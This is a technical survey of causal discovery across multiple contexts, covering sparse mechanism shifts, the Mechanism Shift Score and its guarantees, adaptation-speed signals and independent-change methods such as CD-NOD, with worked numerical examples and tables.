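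According to the second theorem, covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough either. If the VC dimension of H (the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way) is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, then for every ε > 0 there are a Q and a P whose input distributions are within ε of each other and for which the following holds. For every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling satisfies covariate shift but gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

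The proof of the second theorem places the source inputs at odd multiples of a small number and the target inputs at even multiples. If each classifier in H assigns 1 to inputs below some threshold and 0 to the rest, any two classifiers disagree on an interval. If the points are dense enough, every interval contains nearly the same share of both distributions. All the source labels are 0, while the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift because no input occurs in both distributions, and the learner cannot tell which one holds.

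For the first theorem, Ben-David and colleagues confine the interleaved points to a small region that contains all the target inputs but only a fraction ε of the source inputs. A classifier can then fit the target, whatever its labels, with little error on the source. A 2006 paper had already shown that similar inputs and low joint error are together sufficient. Covariate shift is therefore unnecessary when both hold, and it cannot replace either.

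These theorems differ from the equivalence argument because they assume covariate shift, which is itself a strong restriction on change. If the inputs cause the label, covariate shift is a sparse shift, because the distribution of the inputs changes while the label's mechanism stays fixed. So sparse change alone does not guarantee good predictions. A fixed mechanism is useful only where the source data determine it. For example, temperatures measured below two kilometres do not determine the temperature at four unless we assume something about how temperature varies with altitude. The theorems also assume that the learner never sees a label from the target, whereas in causal discovery researchers measure every variable in every context. The theorems are therefore good evidence about prediction in a new context, but they do not prove the claim about causal direction.

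Even when researchers know the causal graph, causal effects carry over to a new population only under similar conditions. *External Validity* (2015) considers a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger people and by 30 among older people. If 70% of people are young in Los Angeles but only 40% in New York, the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points in Los Angeles and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points in New York. The New York result is correct only if the effect within each age group is the same in both cities. *External Validity* marks each mechanism that may differ between populations with an extra node in the graph. Marking every variable means that researchers have no reason to think the populations share any mechanism. This "would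 inhibit any exchange of information" between the populations, so the trial would be uninformative about New York.

A few labelled examples from the new context can help considerably if something is shared between contexts. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in a new population. The causes of the disease predict it in the same way in both populations, but a symptom may or may not. This gives two candidate models, one using only the causes and one also using the symptom. In linear regression with ample source data and n labelled target examples, their procedure can match the best candidate if that candidate's expected error is lower than the others' by at least the order of log(number of candidates)/n. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit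 the candidates, even with unlimited source data. In favourable cases, the number of target examples needed depends only on the number of features, whereas a learner without causal knowledge needs more and more examples as the permitted error shrinks.

### What remains learnable

*Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) states that if the mechanisms of two variables differ in all contexts, or in none, they "reveal no information about the underlying causal mechanisms". This is right about the causal direction between two variables, but too strong as a general claim.

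Researchers still learn the distribution in each context, which is all they need for predictions there. On both readings of the numerical example, the best prediction of Y is X in context 1 and half of X in context 2. If faithfulness holds, researchers also learn the Markov equivalence class, and therefore every arrow that all graphs in the class share. In the collider X1 → X2 ← X3, where X1 and X3 are not linked, this includes both arrows. Researchers can then identify the mechanism P(X2 | X1, X3) in each context, measure how it changes, and predict the effects of interventions, even if every mechanism changes.

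Additional contexts can also expose accidental independences. Suppose again that, in one context, X1 raises X3 by two units through X2 and lowers it by two units directly. X1 and X3 are then independent but become dependent given X2, as they would in the collider X1 → X2 ← X3. A researcher with no other data would conclude that X3 causes X2, when in fact X2 causes X3. If X1 directly lowers X3 by only one unit in a second context, X1 and X3 are dependent there, which rules out the collider graph. All three variables must then be linked, so the second context corrects the error but leaves six possible graphs, including the true one.

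### Which premise each way out gives up

To determine more of the causal structure, researchers must reject at least one of the four premises. Rejecting the shared graph would make the problem worse, because it is the only premise that restricts how contexts may differ. If each context could have its own graph, researchers could no longer use the second context in the last example to correct the error in the first.

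Assuming a particular form for the functions and noise can help, but mostly by making each context informative by itself. The numerical example uses normal noise. If the noise is instead non-normal and the effects are linear, one context is enough to identify the direction, and the parameters may change in any way in the others. These assumptions may not be enough if there are hidden common causes. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) studies the effect of a treatment on an outcome when a hidden variable influences both. With two contexts, the effect is not identifiable if the noise changes for both the treatment and the hidden variable.

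Knowing which mechanisms changed may not be enough to determine causal direction. Yang and colleagues give an example in which X causes Y, and researchers know that a soft intervention changed the mechanism of X in one context and that of Y in the other. The researchers have no data from the unaltered system. The two contexts share no mechanism, so either causal direction can account for any pair of distributions. Data from the unaltered system would resolve the ambiguity, because that context shares one mechanism with each of the others.

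Knowing that an intervention was hard is much more informative. Suppose researchers know they randomized X in context 2 of the numerical example. If Y caused X, randomization would have removed that influence and made the two variables independent. Their covariance in context 2 is 2, so X must cause Y, even though all the parameters changed. Ni describes the same comparison for a chain, where randomizing the middle variable leaves its effect on the last variable intact but removes its association with the first.

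A hard intervention can reveal arrows even if its target is unknown, provided that researchers assume faithfulness to the arrows that remain active. Suppose X1 causes X2 and X3, and X2 also causes X3. Data from one context are then compatible with all six orders of the variables. In a second context, a hard intervention on X2 removes the arrow from X1. X1 and X2 are now independent but become dependent given X3, which indicates that both cause X3. Other graphs could produce this pattern only if their mechanisms cancelled exactly. Mechanisms that may change without restriction can cancel in this way, so assuming faithfulness means giving up part of the premise that they are unrestricted.

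Most methods that use several contexts restrict how mechanisms may change between them. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), such data are interesting because the contexts are assumed to share parts of the causal process. One such assumption is that mechanism shifts are sparse. Another is that the functions are fully invariant, and under this assumption *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* proves that two sufficiently distinct additional contexts identify a graph of any size.

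Ni describes a model in which the effects vary but the noise variances do not. If the slope in context 1 fell from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the noise variance of X on the backward reading would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. This violates the assumption of constant noise variances and rules out the backward reading. If the noise variances could change as well, the backward reading would fit again.

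Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) proved in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* that restricting change in this way does not require knowing the targets. They were motivated by gene editing, which often affects genes other than the intended one. They assume that researchers have data from the unaltered system, that mechanisms outside the targets stay fixed, and that a target's conditional distribution changes whichever other variables it is conditioned on. Researchers can then identify the targets from the data and learn as much about the graph as if they had known the targets. Liang and colleagues' claim that unknown targets prevent researchers from learning anything beyond the Markov equivalence class is therefore correct only without such assumptions.

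The weather stations show why we need the assumption about targets. Between Austria and Switzerland, P(A) changes and P(T | A) does not, which suggests that altitude is the cause. But if mechanisms can change freely, temperature could be the cause instead, with P(T) and P(A | T) both changing in a way that happens to leave P(T | A) unchanged. Observing a sparse change therefore does not establish the causal direction if any kind of change is possible. Squires and colleagues exclude this coincidence by requiring that P(T | A) change whenever temperature is a target.

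A coincidence can prevent identification of the causal direction even when only one mechanism changes. Suppose that, starting from context 1 of the numerical example, the slope falls from 1 to 0.5 and the noise variance of Y rises from 1 to 1.75. The variance of Y stays at 2, because 0.25 + 1.75 = 2. If X causes Y, only the mechanism of Y has changed. If Y causes X, the distribution of Y is unchanged and only the mechanism of X has changed, with the slope falling from 0.5 to 0.25 and the noise variance rising from 0.5 to 0.875. The change is equally sparse in both causal directions, so sparsity does not favour either one.

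## How sparse change reveals causal direction

When some mechanisms differ between two contexts and others do not, the causal factorization usually has fewer changed factors than a factorization with some arrows reversed. Researchers can therefore look for the causal direction by counting the changed factors in each factorization. Perry and colleagues proved that this works for two variables, whatever the form of the functions and the noise, and then extended the method to larger graphs.

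### Two variables

In context 1 of the earlier numerical example, X causes Y, and the variance of X, the slope and the noise variance of Y are all 1. A single mechanism changes in each of the last two columns of the table. The variance of X rises to 4 in one, and the noise variance of Y rises to 3 in the other.

| Reading | Factor | At first | Variance of X rises to 4 | Noise variance of Y rises to 3 |
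|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | P(X): variance | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| X causes Y | P(Y given X): slope, noise variance | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Y causes X | P(Y): variance | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Y causes X | P(X given Y): slope, noise variance | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Each change alters one factor if X is the cause and both factors if Y is the cause. In the last column, the slope of X on Y falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the process that generates X has not changed. The slope falls because Y has become noisier and therefore predicts X less accurately.

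The general proof uses the variable E, which records the context. P(Y) is the same in both contexts exactly when Y is independent of E, and P(X | Y) is the same exactly when X is independent of E given Y. Perry and colleagues assume faithfulness for the graph that includes E, so these independences can hold only if the graph implies them. If X causes Y and one mechanism changes, there are two cases:

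- If P(X) changes, the graph is E → X → Y. Y is connected to E through X, so P(Y) changes. X has an arrow directly from E, and conditioning on Y does not remove that connection, so P(X | Y) changes too.
- If P(Y | X) changes, the graph is X → Y ← E. Y has an arrow directly from E, so P(Y) changes. X and E are independent at first, but Y is a collider, so they become dependent once Y is known, and P(X | Y) changes.

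The correct direction therefore has one changed factor, while the reversed direction has two. Researchers can tell the two apart without knowing which mechanism changed or why. If both mechanisms change or neither does, the counts are equal and don't reveal the direction.

In linear systems, counting changed parameters instead of changed mechanisms can sometimes break the tie. Ghassami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2018) do this in *Multi-domain Causal Structure Learning in Linear Systems*. Each direction has three parameters, as in the table, and under their version of faithfulness, whenever one or two parameters change in the true direction, more change in the reverse direction. For example, if both variances change but the slope of Y on X stays fixed, a case already used in *Learning Causal Structures Using Regression Invariance* (2017), both mechanisms change, but only two parameters change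 in the true direction and usually three in the reverse. If both variances grow by the same factor, however, the reversed slope stays at 0.5 and the parameter counts are equal. This method also assumes linear effects, which Perry and colleagues do not need to assume.

### Counting in larger graphs

With more variables, a variable's conditional distribution can change even though its mechanism does not. This happens in two ways when the candidate graph is in the right Markov equivalence class. The conditional may leave out a true parent through which the change reaches the variable, or it may include a true child that the change also affects. Conditioning on that child opens a path, as conditioning on the collider did.

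Among the weather station variables, for example, altitude affects temperature, and temperature affects snow depth. The other two graphs in this chain's equivalence class are the reversed chain and the fork with temperature as the common cause. The table shows how many conditionals change in each graph for each set of changed mechanisms.

| Mechanisms that change | True chain: altitude → temperature → snow | Fork: altitude ← temperature → snow | Reversed chain: altitude ← temperature ← snow |
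|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Snow depth | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Altitude and temperature | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Altitude and snow depth | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Temperature and snow depth | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The true chain never has a higher count than another graph in any row, but it ties in some. The fork differs from the chain only in the direction of the arrow between altitude and temperature, and its count is higher than the chain's only when exactly one of the mechanisms for these two variables changes. If only the mechanism for snow depth changes, the arrow's direction remains undetermined, even though this is the sparsest possible change. Finding the causal direction therefore depends on which mechanisms change, as well as how many.

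The Mechanism Shift Score adds up these counts over all pairs of contexts. For a candidate graph G,

score(G) = the sum, over all variables X_j and all pairs of contexts, of 1 if P(X_j | parents of X_j in G) differs between the two contexts and 0 if it does not.

No graph scores lower than the true graph, assuming faithfulness for the graph that includes E. If the true mechanism of X_j differs between two contexts, E has a direct arrow to X_j, which no choice of conditioning variables can block. Every conditional distribution of X_j therefore changes, including the one given its parents in G. Each change counted for the true graph is thus also counted for every other graph, and the other graphs may have further changes. This holds for each variable separately as well as for the total.

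The score does not penalize unnecessary arrows. Adding an arrow from altitude to snow depth in the true chain leaves the score unchanged, because altitude provides no further information about snow depth once the temperature is known. Perry and colleagues therefore assume that researchers have already found the Markov equivalence class from conditional independences, and use the score only to choose within it. An error in the equivalence class would carry over into that choice.

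### Why pairs work where pooling fails

The earlier example of six countries, with all four variables, shows why the score compares contexts in pairs. Altitude affects temperature, and temperature affects both snow depth and heating. The equivalence class has four graphs, one for each possible starting variable, with all arrows pointing away from that variable. The table gives the number of country pairs, out of 15, in which each variable's conditional distribution changes.

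| Starting point of the graph | Altitude | Temperature | Snow depth | Heating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (true) | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| Temperature | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 41 |
| Snow depth | 12 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 49 |
| Heating | 12 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 50 |

The true graph has the lowest score, even though every mechanism changes somewhere and one pair of countries shares no mechanism. The second graph reverses only the arrow between altitude and temperature, and its score is seven points higher because exactly one of the true mechanisms for altitude and temperature differs in seven pairs. For example, countries 2 and 3 have the same distribution of altitudes but a different relation between altitude and temperature.

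Pooling loses this information. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines the data from all contexts and adds a single variable for the context. It then tests which variables remain dependent on the context variable whichever other variables are conditioned on, and links those variables to it. If V is linked to the context variable and its neighbour W is not, then W causes V if W is independent of the context without conditioning on V, and V causes W if the independence appears only after conditioning on V.

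This procedure works only if W is not linked to the context variable. In the six countries, all four variables are linked to it, so the procedure directs no arrows beyond those that data from one country would reveal. Adding countries makes this worse, because each new country gives a stable mechanism another chance to change. Huang and colleagues recognize the problem, and their method has a second stage for arrows between two variables that both change.

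The problem comes from representing all the contexts with one variable, which pooling does not require. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also pools the data but adds a separate yes-or-no variable for each altered context, which preserves the information about what changed in each one. The method uses data from the unaltered system as a reference, which Perry and colleagues do not require. It reports only the arrows that the interventions make identifiable.

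Comparing pairs takes more tests, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of contexts. But different graphs share many conditionals, and each distinct conditional needs testing only once per pair. The four graphs in the six-country example contain 16 conditionals, of which 10 are distinct, so the 15 pairs of countries require 150 tests instead of 240. For large graphs, the main obstacle is that an equivalence class can contain very many candidate graphs.

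### How many contexts are enough

Perry and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the true graph is the only one with the lowest score. Suppose that each mechanism differs between two contexts with the same probability r, that mechanisms change independently of one another, and that the contexts are independent draws. Let M be the number of graphs in the equivalence class and n the number of contexts. The argument has four steps:

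1. A wrong graph in the class gives at least one variable, X_j, the wrong parents. It leaves out a true parent of X_j or includes a true child. Call that neighbour Z.
2. If the mechanism of Z differs between two contexts and that of X_j does not, the conditional of X_j changes in the wrong graph but not in the true one. The wrong graph then has a higher score. For any one pair, this happens with probability r(1 − r).
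3. Dividing the n contexts into n/2 separate pairs (rounded down) gives that many independent chances. The wrong graph ties with the true one only if all of them fail, which has probability at most (1 − r(1 − r))^(n/2).
4. There are fewer than M wrong graphs, so the probability that any of them ties is at most M times this.

The probability that the true graph is the unique minimum is therefore at least

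1 − M × (1 − r(1 − r))^(n/2).

Three variables that are all linked to one another have six possible graphs. For M = 6, the bound reaches 95% at these numbers of contexts:

| Probability r that a mechanism differs between two contexts | Contexts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 198 |
| 0.2 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 198 |

The table is symmetric because r(1 − r) has the same value for r and 1 − r. Mechanisms that differ in 95% of pairs are as informative as mechanisms that differ in 5%, and r = 0.5 is the most informative value. At r = 0.95, all three mechanisms differ in about 86% of pairs, which most people would not call sparse. The theorem therefore holds even when change is common, as long as one of two neighbouring mechanisms sometimes changes while the other stays the same. It also requires the mechanisms to change independently, because step 2 multiplies the probability that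 one changes by the probability that the other does not.

The bound is conservative. With 34 contexts there are 561 pairs, but the argument uses only 17 of them, and it ignores changes that reach Z indirectly from other variables. In the six-country example, which has four candidate graphs, even the most favourable r gives a bound of 1 − 4 × 0.75³. This is negative and so guarantees nothing, yet the true graph had the lowest score by a clear margin. The bound is more useful for showing how the difficulty depends on r than for planning a study.

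The printed theorem also covers mechanisms with different shift probabilities, but its bound for that case appears to be wrong. It replaces r in the factor 1 − r with the smallest of the upper bounds on the shift probabilities, which belongs to the most stable mechanism. But the variable with that mechanism may have the same parents in the wrong graph as in the true one, and then the mechanism's stability doesn't help distinguish the two graphs.

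In the chain from altitude to temperature to snow depth, suppose the mechanisms for altitude and temperature each take one of 1,000 equally likely forms in each context, and the mechanism for snow depth takes one of two. With ten contexts, the printed formula gives at least a 29% chance that the true graph is the unique minimum. But the chain and the fork tie unless exactly one of the altitude and temperature mechanisms differs between some pair of contexts, and the chance of this across all 45 pairs is at most 9%. The formula would be safe if it used the largest upper bound. That version agrees with the printed one when all the probabilities are equal, as in the table.

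### Tests on simulated data

Perry and colleagues tested the score on random graphs, mostly with six variables and a 30% chance of an arrow between any two. The effects were nonlinear, and a shift redrew their strengths and the noise level. They repeated each setting 50 times. Every method started from the correct equivalence class, so the simulations measure only how well each method directs arrows. They report recall, the share of all arrows that a method directs, and precision, the share of directed arrows that are correct.

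In the first set of simulations, an oracle reported without error whether each conditional had changed. Half the mechanisms shifted in each of five contexts. When Perry and colleagues increased the number of contexts, the score eventually identified the whole graph, whereas pooling fell back to identifying only the equivalence class. Recall was lower when shifts were very rare or very common, as the bound predicts. The score's advantage over pooling was largest in small graphs. It was smaller in graphs where a few variables have most of the arrows, because one context already determines more of the directions there.

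The second set replaced the oracle with statistical tests on 500 observations from each of three contexts, with two shifts per context. A test designed for linear relations did noticeably worse than two more flexible ones. A kernel test, which can detect almost any form of dependence, gave the best balance of recall and precision. Pooling again had high precision but directed few arrows, and with more contexts it did no better than the equivalence class. Although the effects were nonlinear, the linear method of Ghassami and colleagues did only slightly worse than the kernel version of the score.

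These results confirm the mathematics and show that the method can work with samples of ordinary size. They are not evidence that real systems behave this way, because the simulations had no hidden common causes or cycles, and their shifts were sparse by design.

### Proteins in immune cells

Perry and colleagues also tested the score on real data, using measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions, with roughly 700 to 900 cells in each. Sachs and colleagues, who published the data in 2005, proposed a network of 17 arrows. Its equivalence class does not determine any of the 17 directions. Perry and colleagues took the links from this network and chose their directions using the score with the kernel test.

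One graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows match the published network. The five that do not are:

- **PIP2 → PIP3.** The published network has the opposite direction. Biologists accept that each of these proteins influences the other, so no graph without cycles can be fully right.
- **Mek → Raf.** The published network has Raf → Mek. Many other methods also find Mek → Raf, and Mooij and colleagues consider the published direction a fundamental flaw of the network.
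- **The three arrows among PKA, PKC and P38.** Other methods disagree about these too. Some support P38 → PKC or PKA → PKC, as the score does, but all of them reject its third arrow, P38 → PKA. The graph with the third-lowest score differs from the best one only in having PKA → P38 instead.

The score recovered Mek → Erk, a well-known connection that several other methods missed. Perry and colleagues suggest that at least one of those methods may have missed it because the data were pooled.

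That leaves 12 matching arrows out of 17, which is weak evidence. Tossing a coin for each arrow would match at least 12 about 7% of the time, and there are fewer than 17 independent successes because arrows in the same equivalence class constrain one another. The published network is also an unreliable standard. Some mismatches may be errors in that network, and some matches may be errors that both networks share.

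The shifts were also not very sparse. In the best graph, an average of about 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms (81%) differed between two conditions. This meets the formal condition, which only requires that some mechanisms stay the same. But with r = 0.81 and nine contexts, the bound would guarantee nothing even if there were only two candidate graphs. Perry and colleagues note that violations of the assumptions, such as the feedback loops, may have inflated the number of shifts.

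### When counting gives the wrong answer

The count can favour the wrong direction if mechanisms change in a coordinated way. Suppose again that X causes Y, and that the variance of X, the slope and the noise variance go from 1, 1 and 1 to 1.5, 4/3 and 4/3. The parameters for the reversed direction are then:

- variance of Y = (4/3)² × 1.5 + 4/3 = 4, up from 2
- slope of X on Y = (4/3 × 1.5) / 4 = 0.5, unchanged
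- noise variance of X = (1.5 × 4/3) / 4 = 0.5, unchanged

Both mechanisms in the true graph have changed, but only P(Y) has changed in the reversed graph, so the score is 2 for the true graph and 1 for the reversed one. No other method could do better without further assumptions, because the data would be exactly the same if Y caused X and the variance of Y had doubled.

Ordinary faithfulness does not exclude this case, because X and Y are dependent in both contexts, as the graph implies. But the case violates faithfulness for the graph that includes E. That graph has an arrow from E to X, yet X is independent of E given Y, because P(X | Y) is the same in both contexts. The guarantee that the true graph has the lowest score relies on this stronger form of faithfulness.

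Ghassami and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for linear systems: if the variance of Y, the reversed slope or the reversed noise variance is the same in two contexts, then all three parameters of the true system are also the same. They call this assumption mild because the exceptions have measure zero, so they occur with probability zero if the new parameters come from a continuous distribution. In the example, once the new slope and noise variance are both 4/3, the reversed slope stays at 0.5 only if the variance of X is exactly 1.5.

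As with effects that cancel, this defence is weaker if something tunes the mechanisms to one another, and it does not cover near coincidences. If the three parameters had changed to 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3 instead, the reversed slope and noise variance would both be about 0.496. Detecting such a small change in the slope would take more than 100,000 observations per context, but a few hundred would usually be enough to detect the changes in the true mechanisms. A researcher with 500 observations would therefore probably choose the wrong direction, even though every assumption holds.

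More contexts can overcome an isolated coincidence. Adding a third context to the original example, with parameters 4, 1 and 1, gives both directions a score of 5 over all three pairs. Adding a fourth, with parameters 1, 1 and 2, gives the true direction the lower score, 10 against 11. But if the mechanisms always changed together along the same path, further contexts would only add evidence for the wrong direction.

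Weak statistical tests distort the counts in other ways. Perry and colleagues tested this with two variables, 500 observations per context and a known shift. When only the distribution of the cause changed, the linear and other less flexible methods often missed the change in the reversed conditional, so the two directions tied and the edge stayed undirected. When only the effect's mechanism changed, scoring with the linear test usually gave a direction, but that direction was correct no more often than chance. A poorly fitting test can also indicate changes that did not happen, for example when it fits straight lines to different parts of the same curve.

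A missed change can also help by accident. In a simulation where the noise multiplied the effect, the tests detected changes in the distribution of the cause but not in the mechanism of the effect. When both had changed, the shift looked sparse, so the method found the right direction, although an oracle would have reported a tie. Perry and colleagues noted that counting can still work in this way under dense change. But a weak test is not guaranteed to miss a change in the true graph rather than in the wrong one, and in the example with the near coincidence it misses a change in the wrong graph.

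They also tried a softer score, which adds 1 minus the p-value of each test instead of a zero or a one. It directed more arrows but made more mistakes. This is expected because the p-value of an unchanged conditional is random, with an average of one half. Two graphs that truly tie will therefore almost never have equal soft scores, and the method directs the arrow at random when it should leave it undirected.

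### Adaptation speed as a second signal

Bengio and colleagues measured how quickly a model adapts to changes instead of counting them. A model with the right factorization needs to relearn only the parameters of the changed mechanism, so it should need fewer observations from the new context.

In Bengio and colleagues' main experiment, A causes B, and each variable has 10 possible values. They trained a causal model with the factors P(A) and P(B | A), and another model with the factors P(B) and P(A | B), on plenty of data from one context. Both fitted the data equally well. They then changed P(A) and updated each model by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting its parameters after every new observation. They tested 100 such changes to each of 100 training distributions, for a total of 10,000 runs. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 observations.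 With enough data, the two models became equally good again.

Bengio and colleagues explain this by counting parameters. A distribution over N values has N − 1 free parameters. After a change in P(A), the causal model has to relearn N − 1 parameters, and the reversed model has to relearn all N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 parameters for the causal model and 99 for the reversed model. If P(B | A) changes instead, the causal model has to relearn 90 and the reversed model still has to relearn 99, and they acknowledge that the advantage would be smaller.

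One method learns the causal direction by comparing how well two models adapt, one in which A causes B and one in which B causes A. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that A causes B. After each short episode of adaptation to a new P(A), it raises the probability if the first model predicted the new observations better and lowers it if the second did. When A was the true cause, the probability converged to 1 within 500 episodes.

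The argument has a gap, which Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, set out to close. Standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent do not usually depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T observations, the expected error is at most

(D/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where D is the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones, c sets the size of the steps and B limits the size of the gradients. B is the same for both models, so the main difference between them is D. This is an upper bound and not an exact speed, but in the experiments of Le Priol and colleagues, models with a smaller D did tend to adapt faster.

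For variables with K possible values, a change in the distribution of the cause provably makes D at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the causal model. But a change in the effect can favour either model. When a hard intervention gives Y the same new distribution whatever X is, the causal model has the smaller D only if that distribution is close enough to a point that depends on the original system. Otherwise the reversed model has the smaller D.

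An invented example with two binary variables shows why. X causes Y, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Y is 1 with probability 0.6 if X is 1 and 0.4 if X is 0. The parameters are log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the table gives the squared distance each model's parameters must move.

| Intervention | Model with X as the cause (true) | Model with Y as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that X = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
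| Probability that Y = 1 becomes 0.9, whatever X is | 10.0 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the true model stores the distribution of Y twice, once for each value of X, and both copies have to move to 0.9. The reversed model stores it once. Changing that copy takes 4.8, and removing the dependence of X on Y takes another 0.3. In this example, the model that treats the altered variable as the cause is faster, whether or not that variable is actually the cause.

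Counting changed factors avoids this mistake, because the second intervention changes one factor of the true model and both factors of the reversed one. The Mechanism Shift Score therefore favours the true direction. The score ignores the size of a change, whereas adaptation speed depends on it.

Le Priol and colleagues simulated 100 random systems in which each variable could take 20 values. They first drew each distribution uniformly at random, as Bengio and colleagues had done. The causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was faster on average when the two kinds of intervention were equally common. But this way of drawing the distributions makes the effect more evenly distributed than the cause, so a single context already contains evidence about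 the direction.

When they drew the distributions in a way that removed this asymmetry, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. The errors after interventions on the effect were also large enough to hide the signal from interventions on the cause. Results were similar for normally distributed variables with 10 dimensions, where the causal model had a slight advantage when the cause changed and both models adapted equally fast when the effect changed.

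*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models, and that their updates were concentrated in the modules where the intervention occurred. The location of the updates may therefore be more informative than the speed of adaptation. Le Priol and colleagues likewise suggest inferring which variable the intervention altered, instead of relying on speed alone.

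## Whether independent changes or other restrictions can replace sparsity

Counting changes reveals a causal direction only if some mechanisms stay the same between contexts. Independence of the mechanisms fits more data because it allows all of them to change at once. But Mameche and colleagues, in their 2024 work on confounding, argue that independence alone can't reveal directions, because mechanisms that all change in every context, or never change, "trivially satisfy" it but reveal nothing. Reddy and Balasubramanian agree and add that contexts are "not very useful" unless something restricts how the mechanisms change.

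Other results seem to contradict this. Huang and colleagues direct arrows between variables whose mechanisms both change. In *Causal de Finetti*, Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) proved that independently varying mechanisms can identify a whole causal graph. A year before their remark about triviality, Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023) introduced LINC, a method for data in which every mechanism may change, in *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes*.

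### What a list of changes leaves out

Mameche and colleagues state the principle of independence for the mechanisms themselves, so that the form of one carries no information about the form of another. But their formal assumption in 2024 concerns only the context partitions, which show where a mechanism changes but not what it changes to. If a mechanism differs in every context, its partition puts each context in a group of its own, so all such mechanisms have the same partition. If the conditionals of the reversed graph also differ in every context, they have that partition too, and the partitions can't favour either direction.

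The remark is therefore right about partitions. It is also right about mechanisms that never change, whatever the researcher records. But it is wrong about independent mechanisms that change everywhere, provided the researcher also records their forms.

Suppose X causes Y through Y = bX + noise, and everything is normally distributed with mean zero. The variance of X is 1 or 4, the slope b is 1 or 2, and the noise variance of Y is always 1. Four contexts cover all the combinations. The last three columns give the parameters a researcher would get by assuming that Y causes X.

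| Context | Variance of X | Slope of Y on X | Variance of Y | Slope of X on Y | Noise variance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In the true direction, each variance of X occurs once with each slope, so neither helps to predict the other. In the reversed direction, the slope predicts the variance of Y perfectly. The variance is 2 when the slope is 0.5, 17 when it is 0.47, and 5 when it is 0.8 or 0.4. In all four contexts, the variance of Y equals n/(n − a²), where a is the reversed slope and n is the reversed noise variance.

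This equation holds for any variance of X and any nonzero slope, as long as the noise variance of Y is 1. It would hold across a thousand contexts even if no two shared a mechanism. If Y were the cause, P(Y) and P(X | Y) would have to change together to satisfy the equation in every context. The equivalence argument works because unrestricted change allows this coordination, but independence rules it out. If the noise variance of Y also varied, the dependence between P(Y) and P(X | Y) would be weaker but would usually remain.

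Four of the six pairs of contexts in the table differ in only one mechanism, so the shifts are not dense, and the Mechanism Shift Score correctly gives the true direction the lower score, 8 against 11. The shifts become dense if the variances of X are adjusted slightly to 1, 4, 1.05 and 4.2, and the slopes to 1, 1.05, 2 and 2.1. Then no two contexts share a conditional in either direction, and the score is 12 for both directions. A small variance of X still occurs with a slope near 1 as often as with a slope near 2, but a researcher can see this pattern only by treating values such as 1 and 1.05 as similar, and a list of changes records them only as different.

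### Measuring the dependence between mechanisms

The second stage of Huang and colleagues' method, which they call CD-NOD, uses such similarities. For the direction X → Y, it compares P(X) between every two contexts and enters the similarities in a matrix A. It does the same for P(Y | X) in a matrix B. The dependence between the two mechanisms is then

tr(A H B H) / (tr(A H) × tr(B H)),

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The result is zero if contexts with a similar P(X) are no more likely than others to have a similar P(Y | X). The method repeats the calculation for P(Y) and P(X | Y) and chooses the direction with less dependence. If both values exceed a threshold, it leaves the arrow undirected, since some outside influence may be changing both mechanisms.

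CD-NOD uses graded similarities, but a binary version is enough for the adjusted example. Two distributions count as similar if all their parameters are within 10% of each other, and as dissimilar otherwise. The dependence is then 0 for X → Y and 1/3 for Y → X. If only identical distributions count as similar, the dependence is 1/3 in both directions and no longer distinguishes them. A real application would need many more than four contexts, because a few values can look related by chance.

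Huang and colleagues treat sparse change as a special case of independent change, because if P(cause) changes and P(effect | cause) doesn't, the two are clearly independent. They see usually no reason why only one of them could change, so they regard methods that require a fixed mechanism as rather restrictive.

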